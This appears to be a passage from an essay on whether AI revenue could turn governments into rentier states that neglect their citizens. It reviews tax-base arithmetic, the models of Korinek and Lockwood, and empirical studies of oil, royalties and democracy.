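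At the end of October 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at 81 billion dollars a year. OpenAI told investors that its own was running at about 50 billion a year at the end of September. The two companies have counted revenue in different ways, so the total of 131 billion is only approximate. If every dollar of that revenue were profit, the 21 per cent federal tax on company profits would come to 27.5 billion dollars, or about half of 1 per cent of federal receipts. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, writes that OpenAI expects to reach 70 billion a year by the end of 2026. That figure would raise the share only to 0.6 per cent.

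In practice, these companies probably owe almost no tax on profits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. Corporate tax systems also let companies deduct the cost of their equipment over time, so a company that reinvests everything tends to pay little. The calculation leaves out Google and Meta, whose AI income is hard to separate from the rest of their business. It also leaves out the tax that suppliers pay on their earnings from the chips and buildings AI companies buy with investors' money. Even so, the United States is far from meeting Beblawi's first condition, that rent predominate.

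Individual income and payroll taxes together raise about 4.4 trillion dollars a year. To replace them through a 21 per cent tax, AI companies would need taxable profits of about 21 trillion dollars. That is 160 times the two developers' combined revenue and about 18 per cent of world output, which Mint puts at 118 trillion. If most of the profit were rent and the government took 80 per cent of the profit, 5.5 trillion dollars would be enough. A young company can grow this many times over, as Anthropic did when its revenue rose from 41 million dollars in 2023 to 33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But such growth is much harder when the starting point is over 100 billion dollars and the target is profit.

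### Korinek and Lockwood on the tax base

Korinek and Lockwood consider what governments should tax as AI takes over paid work. They expect the tax base to shift first from labour to consumption, then to AI capital. They don't discuss how this would affect a government's relations with its citizens, but one can work out from these stages whom the government would need at each point.

They begin with the most that a tax on wages can raise, which is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)) as a share of output. α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and two thirds of output goes to workers, as it roughly does now, a wage tax can raise at most 50 per cent of output. If workers get only a tenth, the maximum is 9.5 per cent, and it falls to zero as their share does. The amount in dollars could still rise.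 If output grew tenfold, 9.5 per cent of the new output would be nearly twice 50 per cent of the old. Workers would then matter less to the budget even though they paid more than before.

In the first stage, people no longer earn much but still do most of the consuming, so Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption. A steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, and it reaches people who live off wealth as well as wages. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5 per cent could replace all current US taxes. A token tax on final users, like the one Irwin and colleagues propose, is a consumption tax.

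Whether a government that lives on such taxes needs its citizens depends on where they get the money they spend. If someone without a job lives on a government payment of 20,000 dollars a year and spends all of it, about 5,450 dollars goes back to the government as tax at 37.5 per cent. The government has still paid out about 14,550 dollars more than it received, and it would save money by cutting the payment. People who live on such payments can't be a net source of revenue, however much they buy. The net revenue has to come from people who own capital. The government would still depend on the public at large if most families owned a good deal of capital, but it would depend on a few thousand people if they owned nearly all of it.

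In Korinek and Lockwood's formal model of an economy without labour, the best policy is a consumption tax so high that it removes almost all differences in wealth, combined with equal payments to everyone. This would be very fair, but everyone would live on a government payment. Korinek and Lockwood don't think any country could really do it, since people would avoid a tax that high.

In the second stage, even a tax on consumption stops working, because most of what AI produces goes back into more AI. This could happen because the owners are a handful of people who already have everything they want, or because AI systems control the resources and use them for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood then recommend taxing AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less to take later. In their simplest version, the best rate is about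 4 per cent a year, a common estimate of how much people discount the future. If people are less willing to move consumption from one year to another, the rate rises to about 11 per cent in their example.

This stage is much closer to a rentier state than the other. In the model, the government gets all its revenue from AI capital, and people live entirely on that revenue. They pay no taxes and have no work to withhold. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government wants to make people as well off as possible, so their model shows how much it should harvest from AI capital but can't explain why a ruler who didn't need the people would share the revenue with them.

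### Size, duration and price swings

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, partly because AI will keep improving and can't run out. Whether AI would produce more rent than oil is harder to say than whether it would produce more output. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a total economic impact of 22.5 trillion dollars through 2031, which Anthropic thinks is probably too low. Spread over five or six years, that would be 3 to 4 per cent of world output each year. But this figure includes customers' gains, which will make up most of it if competition keeps prices low. Income from AI would clearly be larger than oil income has ever been only if automation were nearly complete, because nearly all income would then go to the owners of machines, land and other capital.

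Any country with chips and electricity can run AI, whereas oil income has transformed politics only in places that have oil. This exposes many more governments to the incentives the theory describes, but it also makes large rents less likely, because something every country can produce isn't scarce. The claim that AI rents will be larger than oil rents is therefore in some tension with the claim that they will be more widespread, unless a few companies control the technology that all those countries use.

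AI doesn't run out, but each model soon goes out of date, so a single company's income from AI is less durable than income from oil. A government that taxes the whole industry collects revenue whichever company leads. Unlike an oil exporter, whose reserves are finite, it could in principle collect that revenue for as long as the industry existed.

AI revenue might swing more from year to year than oil revenue does. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent in one quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Profits could swing much more sharply than revenue. If a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to extract and sells for 70, a 10 per cent drop in price cuts the rent from 60 dollars to 53, or about 12 per cent. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent. On 100 dollars of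 revenue and 89 dollars of costs, the same drop in price would cut the profit from 11 dollars to 1, or about 90 per cent. This assumes the company couldn't reduce its costs, but Tully calculates that 70 per cent of the 630 billion dollars in infrastructure deals he examined cannot be cancelled. A government that relied on taxing those profits could lose most of its revenue in a bad year. If the industry stabilised and margins rose, the swings would shrink.

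In an oil state, a fall in revenue can help citizens because it gives the government a reason to build up other industries and tax them. It might not help citizens in a state funded by AI, because a drop in the price of AI, unlike a drop in the price of oil, makes it cheaper to replace workers such as accountants and builders. The government would then have less revenue from AI and could also collect less tax from its people.

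## Why a government that does not tax might neglect or ignore its citizens

Rentier state theory gives two reasons why taxes affect how a government treats its people, which writers often fail to distinguish. The investment link is that a government that taxes output collects more when its citizens become more productive, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. The bargaining link is that taxpayers can withhold money or ask for something in return, and may watch more closely how the government spends their money.

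Either link can hold without the other. A ruler who taxed the harvests of peasants too frightened to complain would still gain from better harvests. A government that charged every household the same fixed sum would collect no more when households became more productive, but would still have to get them to pay.

### The investment link

Suppose a school place costs a government 1,000 dollars and adds 6,000 dollars to what the pupil produces over a lifetime. A government that takes 25 per cent of output in tax gets back 1,500 dollars, a gain of 500. At 10 per cent, it gets back 600 dollars and loses 400. It breaks even at about 17 per cent (1,000 divided by 6,000). The country gains 5,000 dollars from the place at any of these rates, but below 17 per cent the government loses money on it.

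This example applies Luciani's arithmetic about allocation states to one pupil. Schools become an expense that brings the government no revenue, which makes them easier to cut. An oil state may still keep them open, because it can easily afford to lose 400 dollars a place and its ruler may want educated citizens for reasons unrelated to revenue.

The example works only if the 6,000 dollars is already discounted for delay. A child who starts school at six will pay no income tax for at least ten years. If the 1,500 dollars arrived 25 years after the government paid for the school place, and the government could borrow at 3 per cent, it would be worth only about 716 dollars at the time of payment, and the place would lose money even at the higher tax rate. Politicians who expect to leave office in four years won't see any of that revenue. So tax revenue probably explains only part of why democracies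 fund schools. It better explains investment in ports and roads, because trade can respond to them within a few years.

### The bargaining link

A government that taxes its people needs some cooperation from them, because they can hide income, work for cash, move their savings abroad or refuse to pay. A ruler who needs the money may spend less on collecting it if he gives taxpayers a say in how it is used than if he hires more collectors. A government does not need this cooperation to collect oil income.

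The claim that taxpayers also watch spending more closely is less obvious. Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, ask why wasting a dollar of resource revenue should be worse than wasting a dollar of tax revenue. If the mayor steals the money for a school roof, the roof leaks whether the money came from resources or taxes. They call the theoretical foundations of this part of rentier state theory weak or non-existent.

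Voters might hold a government to account more strictly for taxes than for royalties, the payments companies make for extracting oil or minerals, for at least two reasons. Taxpayers know roughly what they have paid, while few people know what their town received in royalties. People may also mind losing money they have held more than missing out on money they never had. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) sets out a model in which either reason could have this effect. Borge and colleagues' question also doesn't affect the point about withholding, since citizens can withhold taxes but not oil.

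Researchers have looked for these effects by comparing municipalities within one country. The municipalities share a constitution, a currency and a court system, so these can't explain differences in how the towns are run. Comparisons between whole countries have to deal with many more rival explanations. The municipal studies mostly provide evidence about the bargaining link, because mayors rarely stay in office long enough to collect taxes from the children educated during their terms.

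### Larger budgets in Brazil

Brazil's federal government shares out a large fund among municipalities by population bracket. A town of 10,200 people is entitled to more than a town of 10,180 in the same state, although the two hardly differ otherwise. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) uses seven such population thresholds to estimate how extra money affects local politics. In municipalities with fewer than 50,000 people, the fund supplies about 40 per cent of revenue and local taxes only 6 per cent.

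Brollo and colleagues measured corruption using an audit programme that began in 2003. Federal auditors choose municipalities by public lottery, review their use of federal money and publish every irregularity they find, such as rigged tenders and inflated invoices. A 10 per cent increase in transfers raised the incidence of corruption by 4.7 percentage points on a broad measure and by 7.3 points on a measure limited to severe violations. The relative increases they report imply that corruption was already common, with auditors finding it in the broad sense in about four fifths of cases and severe violations in a little under half.

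The extra money also lowered the share of challengers with a college degree by 2.7 percentage points and raised the incumbent mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see the services a mayor provides but not what he steals. The same theft leaves a less noticeable gap in services when the budget is larger, so he can steal more without losing votes. The prospect of stealing more attracts worse challengers, which makes voters more willing to put up with the incumbent. As the model predicts, voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds.

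This result is often cited in support of rentier state theory, but the model depends on the size of a budget, not its source. Theft would be just as easy to hide in a large budget funded by local taxes, unless taxpayers were better informed about it. Money that residents did not pay in can also still benefit them. Brollo and colleagues mention work by Stephan Litschig on the same transfers in the 1980s, which found that larger transfers raised spending on schools and improved literacy.

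Oil money in Brazil seems to have reached citizens less well. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared municipalities with different amounts of oil output. Those with more oil received more revenue and reported spending more on public goods and services. But household surveys and administrative records showed that infrastructure, social transfers, public services and household incomes improved less than the reported spending would suggest, if they improved at all. An earlier version of the paper (Caselli and Michaels, 2009) used news reports and federal police data to look for the missing money, and found that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors.

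Neither study shows how the same mayors would have spent tax revenue. Perhaps these towns waste most of any revenue they get, in which case oil is not the cause of the waste.

### Royalties and property tax in Colombia

Martínez tried to make the missing comparison by studying 969 Colombian municipalities from 2005 to 2011. He looked for changes in oil royalties and property tax that the municipalities had not caused.

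He used the world price of oil to study the effect of royalties. Colombia accounts for less than 1 per cent of world oil exports, so events in a Colombian town do not affect the price, but when the price rises, towns where companies already pump oil receive more royalties. In 2008, when the price peaked, the average oil town received 100,000 pesos per person more than in 2005, an increase equal to about a fifth of the average municipality's total revenue.

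For property tax, Martínez used updates to the land register, in which a national agency reassesses all the property in a municipality and tax bills rise accordingly. The law requires an update every five years, but on average the municipalities waited more than eleven. The agency largely decides the timing, and Martínez found that it was related to only one of the thirty local characteristics he examined. An update raised property tax revenue by about 25 per cent.

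He then looked at schools, health and water. The law obliged municipalities to spend at least 75 per cent of their royalties on these services until they met set targets, which most oil towns were far from meeting. Municipalities could spend property tax more or less as they liked, so the comparison favoured royalties.

Property tax still improved services much more than royalties did. An extra 10,000 pesos per head in property tax, roughly 4 dollars at the 2004 exchange rate, raised school enrolment by 1.4 per cent and improved an index of water quality by 14 per cent. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect on either. Updating the land register also raised the chance that a town's water was fit to drink by 7.6 percentage points. Infant mortality didn't change with either kind of revenue. Overall, Martínez could detect a benefit from the tax and none from the royalties. He describes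 the tax's effects as at least ten times larger, but that ratio means little because the effect of royalties is close to zero.

He also checked several other explanations:

- Oil towns might simply be badly run. But updates to the land register improved services in oil towns about as much as elsewhere.
- Royalties might pay for large projects that take years to finish. But services in oil towns had not improved by the end of the seven years he studied, and by some measures they had got worse.
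- High oil prices attract migrants and armed groups, which could make services worse for reasons unrelated to the budget. Activity by the FARC guerrillas did rise with the oil price, but allowing for it, and for population growth, hardly changed the results.

The evidence on why the source of revenue mattered is weaker. Higher royalties made a national watchdog more likely to prosecute the mayor and senior officials, find them guilty and remove them from office, while higher property tax appeared to make this less likely. Property tax also seemed to make protests about local services more common, while royalties seemed to make them less common. Both patterns fit the idea that taxpayers watch and complain more, but the difference between the two sources was not statistically significant in either case, so it could be due to chance.

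Colombian mayors could not run for re-election, so fear of losing the next vote probably does not explain the results. If taxpayers did influence their mayors, it was probably through protests, complaints to the watchdog or pressure on the elected council. Martínez also cites experiments by Laura Paler and Lucy Martin in which people were more willing to hold a government to account when it taxed them. These experiments and his results on services make a reasonable case for the bargaining link where residents can complain safely and an outside body can remove a mayor.

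Both links assume that governments with windfalls tax less. In 2012, Colombia redistributed royalties among its municipalities. The economist Brigitte Castaneda found that towns that lost royalties collected more tax afterwards, though not enough to make up the loss, while towns that gained royalties collected less tax, leaving their total income unchanged.

### Hydropower in Norway

Borge and colleagues compared Norwegian municipalities, some of which are small and earn a great deal from hydropower. In the eight richest, power revenue made up about half or more of the budget in 2007. A municipality's share depends largely on steep rivers and rain, which local politicians cannot influence.

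They separated two hypotheses. The first, which they call the Paradox of Plenty, is that more revenue from any source makes a local government less efficient. The second, the Rentier State hypothesis, is that resource revenue reduces efficiency more than other revenue does. They measured each municipality's efficiency from 2001 to 2007 by dividing an index of its output in six services, including schools and care for the elderly, by its spending on them.

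The Paradox of Plenty held up well. With geography and rainfall used to isolate the effect of revenue, an extra 1,000 kroner per head, about 165 dollars, lowered efficiency by an estimated 2.6 percentage points. Residents probably still got something for the money, though. Average revenue in the sample was about 23,000 kroner per head, so an extra 1,000 was a 4.3 per cent increase. If spending on the six services rose by the same percentage, output would have risen by a little under 2 per cent.

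The results did not support the Rentier State hypothesis, because hydropower revenue, if anything, did less harm than other revenue. An extra 1,000 kroner from hydropower lowered efficiency by 3.0 points, while the same amount from other sources lowered it by 3.9.

Borge and colleagues call this second test preliminary. They used data on rivers and rainfall to help isolate changes in hydropower revenue, but had no similar method for other revenue. The result also reverses when they compare municipalities instead of following each one over time. And "other revenue" combines local taxes with grants from the central government, which also sets most local tax rates. A larger grant gives Norwegians no more reason to watch their council than higher electricity sales do.

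For this reason, the Norwegian and Colombian results conflict less than they seem to. Martínez studied a rise in a tax that residents pay on their own property, which is a much better test of whether paying taxes makes people watch their government. Borge and colleagues have the stronger evidence that large budgets lead to waste whatever their source. Both effects could be real, and they would then reinforce each other in a state funded by oil, because its budget is large and its citizens don't pay for it.

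It is harder to say how far these findings apply to national governments. Brazilian mayors face federal auditors, and Colombian mayors face a national watchdog. Borge and colleagues point out that national politicians have more room than local ones to change laws and institutions. A king who wastes oil money can abolish the auditor, so the municipal studies may understate the effect of oil money on national governments.

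### New taxes in the Gulf

If people demand little of a government that doesn't tax them, they should demand more once it does. The Gulf monarchies have provided a rough test of this since 2018, when they began introducing new taxes after oil prices fell in 2014.

| Country | Tax | Rate and start |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Value added tax (VAT) | 5 per cent from January 2018, 15 per cent from July 2020 |
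| United Arab Emirates | VAT | 5 per cent from January 2018 |
| United Arab Emirates | Corporate tax | 9 per cent on profits above 375,000 dirhams (about 102,000 dollars), for financial years starting from June 2023 |
| Bahrain | VAT | 5 per cent from January 2019, 10 per cent from January 2022 |
| Oman | VAT | 5 per cent from April 2021 |
| Oman | Personal income tax | 5 per cent on yearly income above 42,000 rials (about 109,000 dollars), planned for January 2028 |

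Saudi Arabia and Oman have introduced VAT without making political concessions. Within a week of Saudi Arabia introducing the tax and raising petrol prices in January 2018, the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals a month for state employees for a year. In 2020 the government tripled the tax and stopped a cost-of-living allowance at nearly the same time. The country still has no elected national parliament, and it imprisons people who criticise the government. In Oman, young people demonstrated in Sohar and other towns about five weeks after VAT began. They mainly wanted work, and the sultan promised up to 32,000 jobs, many of them in the state, but gave them no new political voice.

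Kuwait's experience suggests that political representation can also prevent taxation. All six Gulf monarchies agreed in 2016 to introduce VAT, but members of Kuwait's elected parliament, which could block the tax, opposed it. Kuwait introduced a 15 per cent tax on large multinational companies in January 2025, less than a year after the emir suspended the parliament. This sequence is the reverse of "no taxation without representation". Kuwait is only one case, though, and Qatar also held back from VAT without a strong parliament.

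The Gulf is a poor test of whether taxation leads citizens to bargain with their rulers, because the rulers have chosen taxes that most citizens hardly notice. VAT is hidden in prices. Foreigners, who make up around nine tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, pay much of it and can't vote or easily protest. Corporate tax falls on firms. Officials expect Oman's income tax to apply to about 1 per cent of the population. A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret where complaining is dangerous. And the tax changes are less than a decade old, whereas bargains over tax and representation in Europe took generations.

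Some scholars nevertheless call the region "post-rentier", pointing to new taxes, cuts to fuel and electricity subsidies, and the growth of income from outside oil. In Saudi Arabia, oil supplied about 60 per cent of government revenue in 2024, down from almost 90 per cent ten years earlier and below the 75 per cent that Drago and Laine give. That would still be above the cut-off of one half that Cardin used for rentier states. Gray's term, "late rentierism", fits these changes better than "post-rentier" because it allows for a more active economic policy without implying that rulers have become answerable to taxpayers.

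Much of the tax revenue also depends indirectly on oil. When a Saudi government clerk spends an oil-funded salary, some of it returns as VAT, which the budget records as non-oil revenue. The state has still paid the clerk more than it gets back, as it has with people who live on government payments. The clerk has something to lose by complaining and has little leverage over the government. Private firms that sell to such clerks are in a similar position, but firms that export goods or serve tourists earn money the government did not first hand out. The share of revenue from these exporters and tourism firms would be a better measure of whether the Gulf is leaving rentierism than the share from taxes.

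### If AI firms paid the taxes

A government funded by AI firms could have an investment problem that higher taxes would not solve. In an oil state, the school place still adds 6,000 dollars to output, but the government taxes too lightly to collect enough of it, so it could solve the problem by raising the tax rate. If labour-replacing AI cut what the place adds to output to 600 dollars, a 25 per cent tax would bring in 150 dollars, and even a 100 per cent tax would not cover the cost. Both the government and the country would lose money on the place, and anyone who wanted to keep the school open would have to defend it on non-financial grounds.

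If AI mostly assisted workers, governments would have more reason to invest in their citizens. A place that added 12,000 dollars to output would pay for itself even at a tax rate of 10 per cent. Judging by Nayebi's model, this could last a long time if some human tasks stayed hard to automate. The case for expecting neglect therefore depends much more on how completely AI replaces people than on who pays the government.

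A tax on AI firms differs from oil income because the firms can bargain. A state-owned oilfield gives a ruler money that no one can withhold, but a company that paid a fifth of a government's revenue could ask for weaker regulation or cheap electricity in return for staying. Unlike a rentier state, such a government would depend on its taxpayers, but only on a handful of them, and citizens would lose influence to those firms. If the government owned the firms outright, it would be closer to an oil monarchy.

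The Brazilian and Norwegian evidence suggests that if AI revenue made budgets several times larger, voters would find it harder to tell how much of the money a government wasted or stole, even in a democracy where they still paid some tax. This further problem doesn't depend on anyone's bargaining power. Martínez's results suggest that a visible tax on residents might help keep them attentive, but nobody knows whether that would work if people paid the tax out of an allowance from the same government.

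Neither link fully explains why governments spend on people, since voters can demand schools whether or not schools raise revenue. Rich democracies spend about 8 per cent of their output on pensions, although pensions don't make retired people more productive. They do so largely because retired people vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Pensioners can also argue that they paid in for forty years. People who had never had a job would have to claim their share as citizens instead, and they would need elections that could still remove a government that refused them.

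## The evidence on whether oil weakens democracy

The Brazilian, Colombian and Norwegian studies compared municipalities, whose governments don't control whether a country holds national elections. To learn whether oil weakens national democracy, researchers have to compare countries, which differ in wealth, religion, history and much else. Early work on rentier states rarely made such comparisons. Most of it concerned the Middle East, where nearly every government had been authoritarian since independence, so there were hardly any democracies to compare with the dictatorships.

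### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) widened the comparison to 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each country a yearly score from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), using the Polity data set, which rates how a country chooses its leader and what limits the leader's power. He measured oil as the value of fuel exports, including gas and coal, as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), and measured other minerals the same way.

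He then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. Leaving out a constant and a term for each year, his result was:

score = 0.253 × score five years earlier − 0.0346 × oil − 0.0459 × minerals + 0.922 × log of income per head − 0.018 × Muslim percentage of the population + 1.47 if the country belongs to the OECD

Ross measured each country's oil, minerals and income five years before its democracy score. This makes it less likely, though not impossible, that he mistook an effect of dictatorship for a cause of it. By his estimate, a country that relied on oil exports as much as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points out of 10 because of its oil.

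But oil also makes a country richer, and in the formula higher income raises the democracy score. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of 1,720 dollars a head, the average in Ross's data, finds a field that exports 10 billion dollars' worth of oil a year. Oil exports then make up 22.5 per cent of the larger economy, which lowers the score by 0.78 points. Income rises by 500 dollars a head, which raises the score by 0.24, so the net loss is 0.54 points. The net loss would be 0.93 points if income had started at 800 dollars a head, and only 0.16 if it had started at 8,000 dollars.

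Ross concludes that oil does more harm in poor countries, which fits the lack of visible harm in Norway or Britain. But he acknowledges in a footnote that this pattern follows from how he set up his formula. In it, an extra 500 dollars a head counts for more in a poor country, and the same oil field is a larger share of a small economy. He didn't test separately whether a given degree of reliance on oil does less damage in rich countries.

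He tested whether other exports had the same effect. Countries that exported a lot of food were, if anything, slightly more democratic. This fits rentier state theory, because farming employs many people and the money goes to private sellers first. He also checked whether the result depended on one region. When he controlled for anything else the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula have in common, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. Much of the worldwide result therefore came from these states, most of which are monarchies.

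### Testing the three mechanisms

Ross tested each of his three mechanisms by adding measures of it to the formula. If oil hurts democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, oil's estimated effect should shrink once the formula includes taxes.

Ross's "rentier effect" covers low taxes, generous spending and the use of state money to prevent independent groups, such as business associations, from forming. Governments that raised 10 percentage points more of their revenue from taxes on goods, income and profits scored about 0.2 points higher for democracy. Taking taxes into account shrank the estimate for oil by 17 per cent, and taking government spending into account shrank it by 7 per cent. Ross had no direct measure of independent groups, so he used the size of government as a stand-in. Larger governments were less democratic, but allowing for this left the estimate for oil unchanged.

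The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he used tax figures from two or three years earlier. He infers that people respond to a tax rise straight away or not at all. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers and taxpayers slowly bargain their way to representative government, as they did in Europe. His measure also counts taxes on company profits, so a government funded by taxes on a few private oil companies, or on AI companies, could look the same as one that taxed everybody.

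Ross tested the repression effect by looking at armed forces. Oil exporters spent more on theirs relative to the size of their economies, and controlling for this spending shrank the estimated effect of oil by 6 per cent. But they did not have more soldiers, and controlling for the number of soldiers made the estimate 7 per cent larger. If repression were part of the explanation, the estimate should have shrunk. Ross also found no sign that ethnic tension explained the military spending. Military budgets are a rough measure of repression, because they include weapons that are of little use against a demonstration, such as fighter jets, and may leave out the secret police.

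Ross tested the modernisation effect with eleven measures of social change, such as the kinds of work people did and how many went to school. Countries were more democratic where more men worked in industry or services and where more women worked in industry, but less democratic where more women worked in services. He found only weak evidence that oil affects any of these employment shares. Schooling, life expectancy and the growth of cities had no detectable link with democracy in these tests, although his figures for secondary schools covered only 48 countries.

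Ross calls his tests of the mechanisms suggestive, which seems right. Controlling for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, more than any other single measure did. Low taxes may matter more than this figure implies, because poor measures would understate a mechanism's importance. Still, his study gives weaker support to the claim that governments ignore people they don't tax than to the claim that oil weakens democracy.

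### Comparing a country with itself

Ross reports in another footnote that the estimate for oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Ten years later, Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) based its case against the political resource curse on comparisons of this kind.

Comparing different countries can mislead in at least two ways. The first is that bad government can make a country more reliant on oil. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil a year. One is peaceful and has honest courts and a GDP of $200 billion, so oil exports are 5 per cent of GDP. In the other, a dictator has ruined farms and factories, leaving a GDP of $20 billion, so oil exports are 50 per cent. A study like Ross's would find that the country more reliant on oil was less democratic, but here the dictatorship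 caused the reliance. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and poor institutions lead countries to depend on resources.

Measuring oil by its value per person avoids this problem, because both countries would get the same figure if they had the same population. It doesn't avoid the other problem, which is that countries with oil may share some lasting feature, such as a history of rule by a single family, that would have kept them undemocratic anyway. Researchers deal with lasting features by using fixed effects, which means they compare each country only with its own baseline, so anything about a country that never changes drops out of the calculation.

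Saudi Arabia has been an autocracy for as long as it has had oil, so we can learn almost nothing about oil's effect on democracy by comparing the country with its own past. To observe more change within countries, Haber and Menaldo collected data going back as far as 1800.

Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, plotting each country's resource income against its democracy score. The two moved in opposite directions, as the political curse predicts, in only 8 countries. They rose and fell together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also ran a regression with fixed effects on 163 countries between 1800 and 2006. An extra $1,000 of oil income per person raised a country's democracy score by 0.055 points the following year, on a scale of 0 to 100. In their model, a country closes 8.7 per cent of the gap to its long-run level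 each year, so the long-run gain would be about 0.6 points (0.055 divided by 0.087), which is tiny but in the opposite direction from a curse. They concluded that oil and minerals do not cause dictatorship and might even help democracy slightly.

### After the nationalisations of the 1970s

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used Haber and Menaldo's data to test whether oil's effect on democracy had changed over the two centuries the data cover. Most of those years can't help answer the question, because few countries, if any, produced much oil. No country produced any before 1860, and none produced $100 worth per person, at 2007 prices, until Mexico in 1918. Only four countries had reached that level by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

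Andersen and Ross then calculated how likely a country was to become a democracy in a given year. The table gives the percentages for countries below and above two levels of oil income per person.

| Period | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981 to 2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1981, oil made no difference to how often countries became democratic. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democratic at a rate of 3.70 per cent a year, compared with 1.56 per cent for countries with at least 100 dollars' worth of oil per person. If those rates held steady, 56 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second would become democratic within 22 years. The rate for oil producers as a whole hardly changed between the two periods, so they mainly missed a wave of democratisation that reached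 other countries. Transitions became much rarer only among the largest producers.

Andersen and Ross offer an explanation based on who received the rent. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Then governments began to renegotiate contracts or seize the companies' local assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Oil prices also rose sharply in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79. A ruler with a national oil company could use it to hand out contracts and jobs and keep those deals secret.

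The timing fits, but it doesn't show that nationalisation was the cause. Mahdavy was already describing Iran as a rentier state in 1970, before the main wave of nationalisations. Andersen and Ross think that governments' oil income passed a threshold in the mid to late 1970s, which let dictators withstand the pressures that brought down others in the 1980s and 1990s. They say they can't prove this because they lacked reliable data on when each country took control of its oil. Prices also rose at the same time as the nationalisations, and a government that still received only half the profit on each barrel would have grown much richer when the price quadrupled. Oil exporters may also have become more valuable allies, giving foreign powers more reason to protect their rulers.

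Andersen and Ross repeated Haber and Menaldo's regressions with the same controls, including fixed effects, but allowed the effect of oil to change at a chosen year. They found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy scores after that year, though the size of the effect depends on the year chosen. In one version, an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 when the chosen year was 1980, and by 4.7 points when it was 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil income explains about 3 per cent of the variation in scores among oil producers after 1984, so even if they are right about the direction of the effect, other factors account for most of these countries' movement towards or away from democracy.

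Andersen and Ross also object to comparing each country with itself. The oil states that Haber and Menaldo studied became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy, so the oil states' gains aren't evidence against a curse. This objection is a good one, but it applies to only about half of Haber and Menaldo's study, which also compared oil states with neighbours that had few resources. When Andersen and Ross reran that second comparison with a break at 1980, the effect of oil on democracy after 1980 was negative in all four of their tests and statistically significant in three.

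### AI income in private hands

If Andersen and Ross are right about ownership, oil did little to keep dictators in power when private companies kept most of the rent. AI is at a similar stage in 2026, because governments collect very little of the income from it. On this reading, large AI profits alone would not turn a government into a rentier. That risk would arise if the government took over the companies or taxed away most of their earnings.

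Andersen and Ross note that their result agrees with the work of Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who studied the former Soviet republics and argue that oil does harm only where the government dominates the industry. This is a problem for some proposed remedies for the intelligence curse. A state that nationalised its AI industry to pay everyone an income would be doing roughly what oil exporters did in the 1970s.

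There are still reasons to worry under private ownership, however. The Seven Sisters were foreign companies in the countries where they pumped oil, and they took much of the profit abroad. An AI company can spend its profits on lobbying and election campaigns in its home country, and none of these studies measures what that does to a democracy. Also, if AI replaced workers, governments would lose income and payroll tax whoever owned it, giving them a strong reason to seek a share of the AI companies' profits.

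### Discoveries, prices and development

Both sides of this dispute rely on changes in oil income that a government can influence by inviting drilling companies in, scaring them away or pumping faster when it is short of money. Several researchers have therefore looked for changes that rulers don't control.

Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), used the timing and size of oil discoveries around the world to estimate oil's effect on democracy. A government can decide how hard to search but not how much oil is there. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, pushes a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. The effect was larger where the oil was of good quality and cheap to extract, as expected if rent is what matters. But very few countries have found that much oil, and the estimates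 became less precise when he measured discoveries per person. The amount per person is the better measure for rentier state theory, since a government can buy off two million citizens with 100 billion barrels far more easily than two hundred million.

The world price of oil is also outside most governments' control. A popular claim called the First Law of Petropolitics holds that oil-rich autocrats crack down harder as the price goes up. Romain Wacziarg tested this claim and found no support for it. His result is stronger evidence against a quick response to prices than against a slow one. Andersen and Ross point out that most oil states save money in good years and borrow in bad ones, so their budgets swing less than the price does. They also note that political institutions rarely change from one year to the next.

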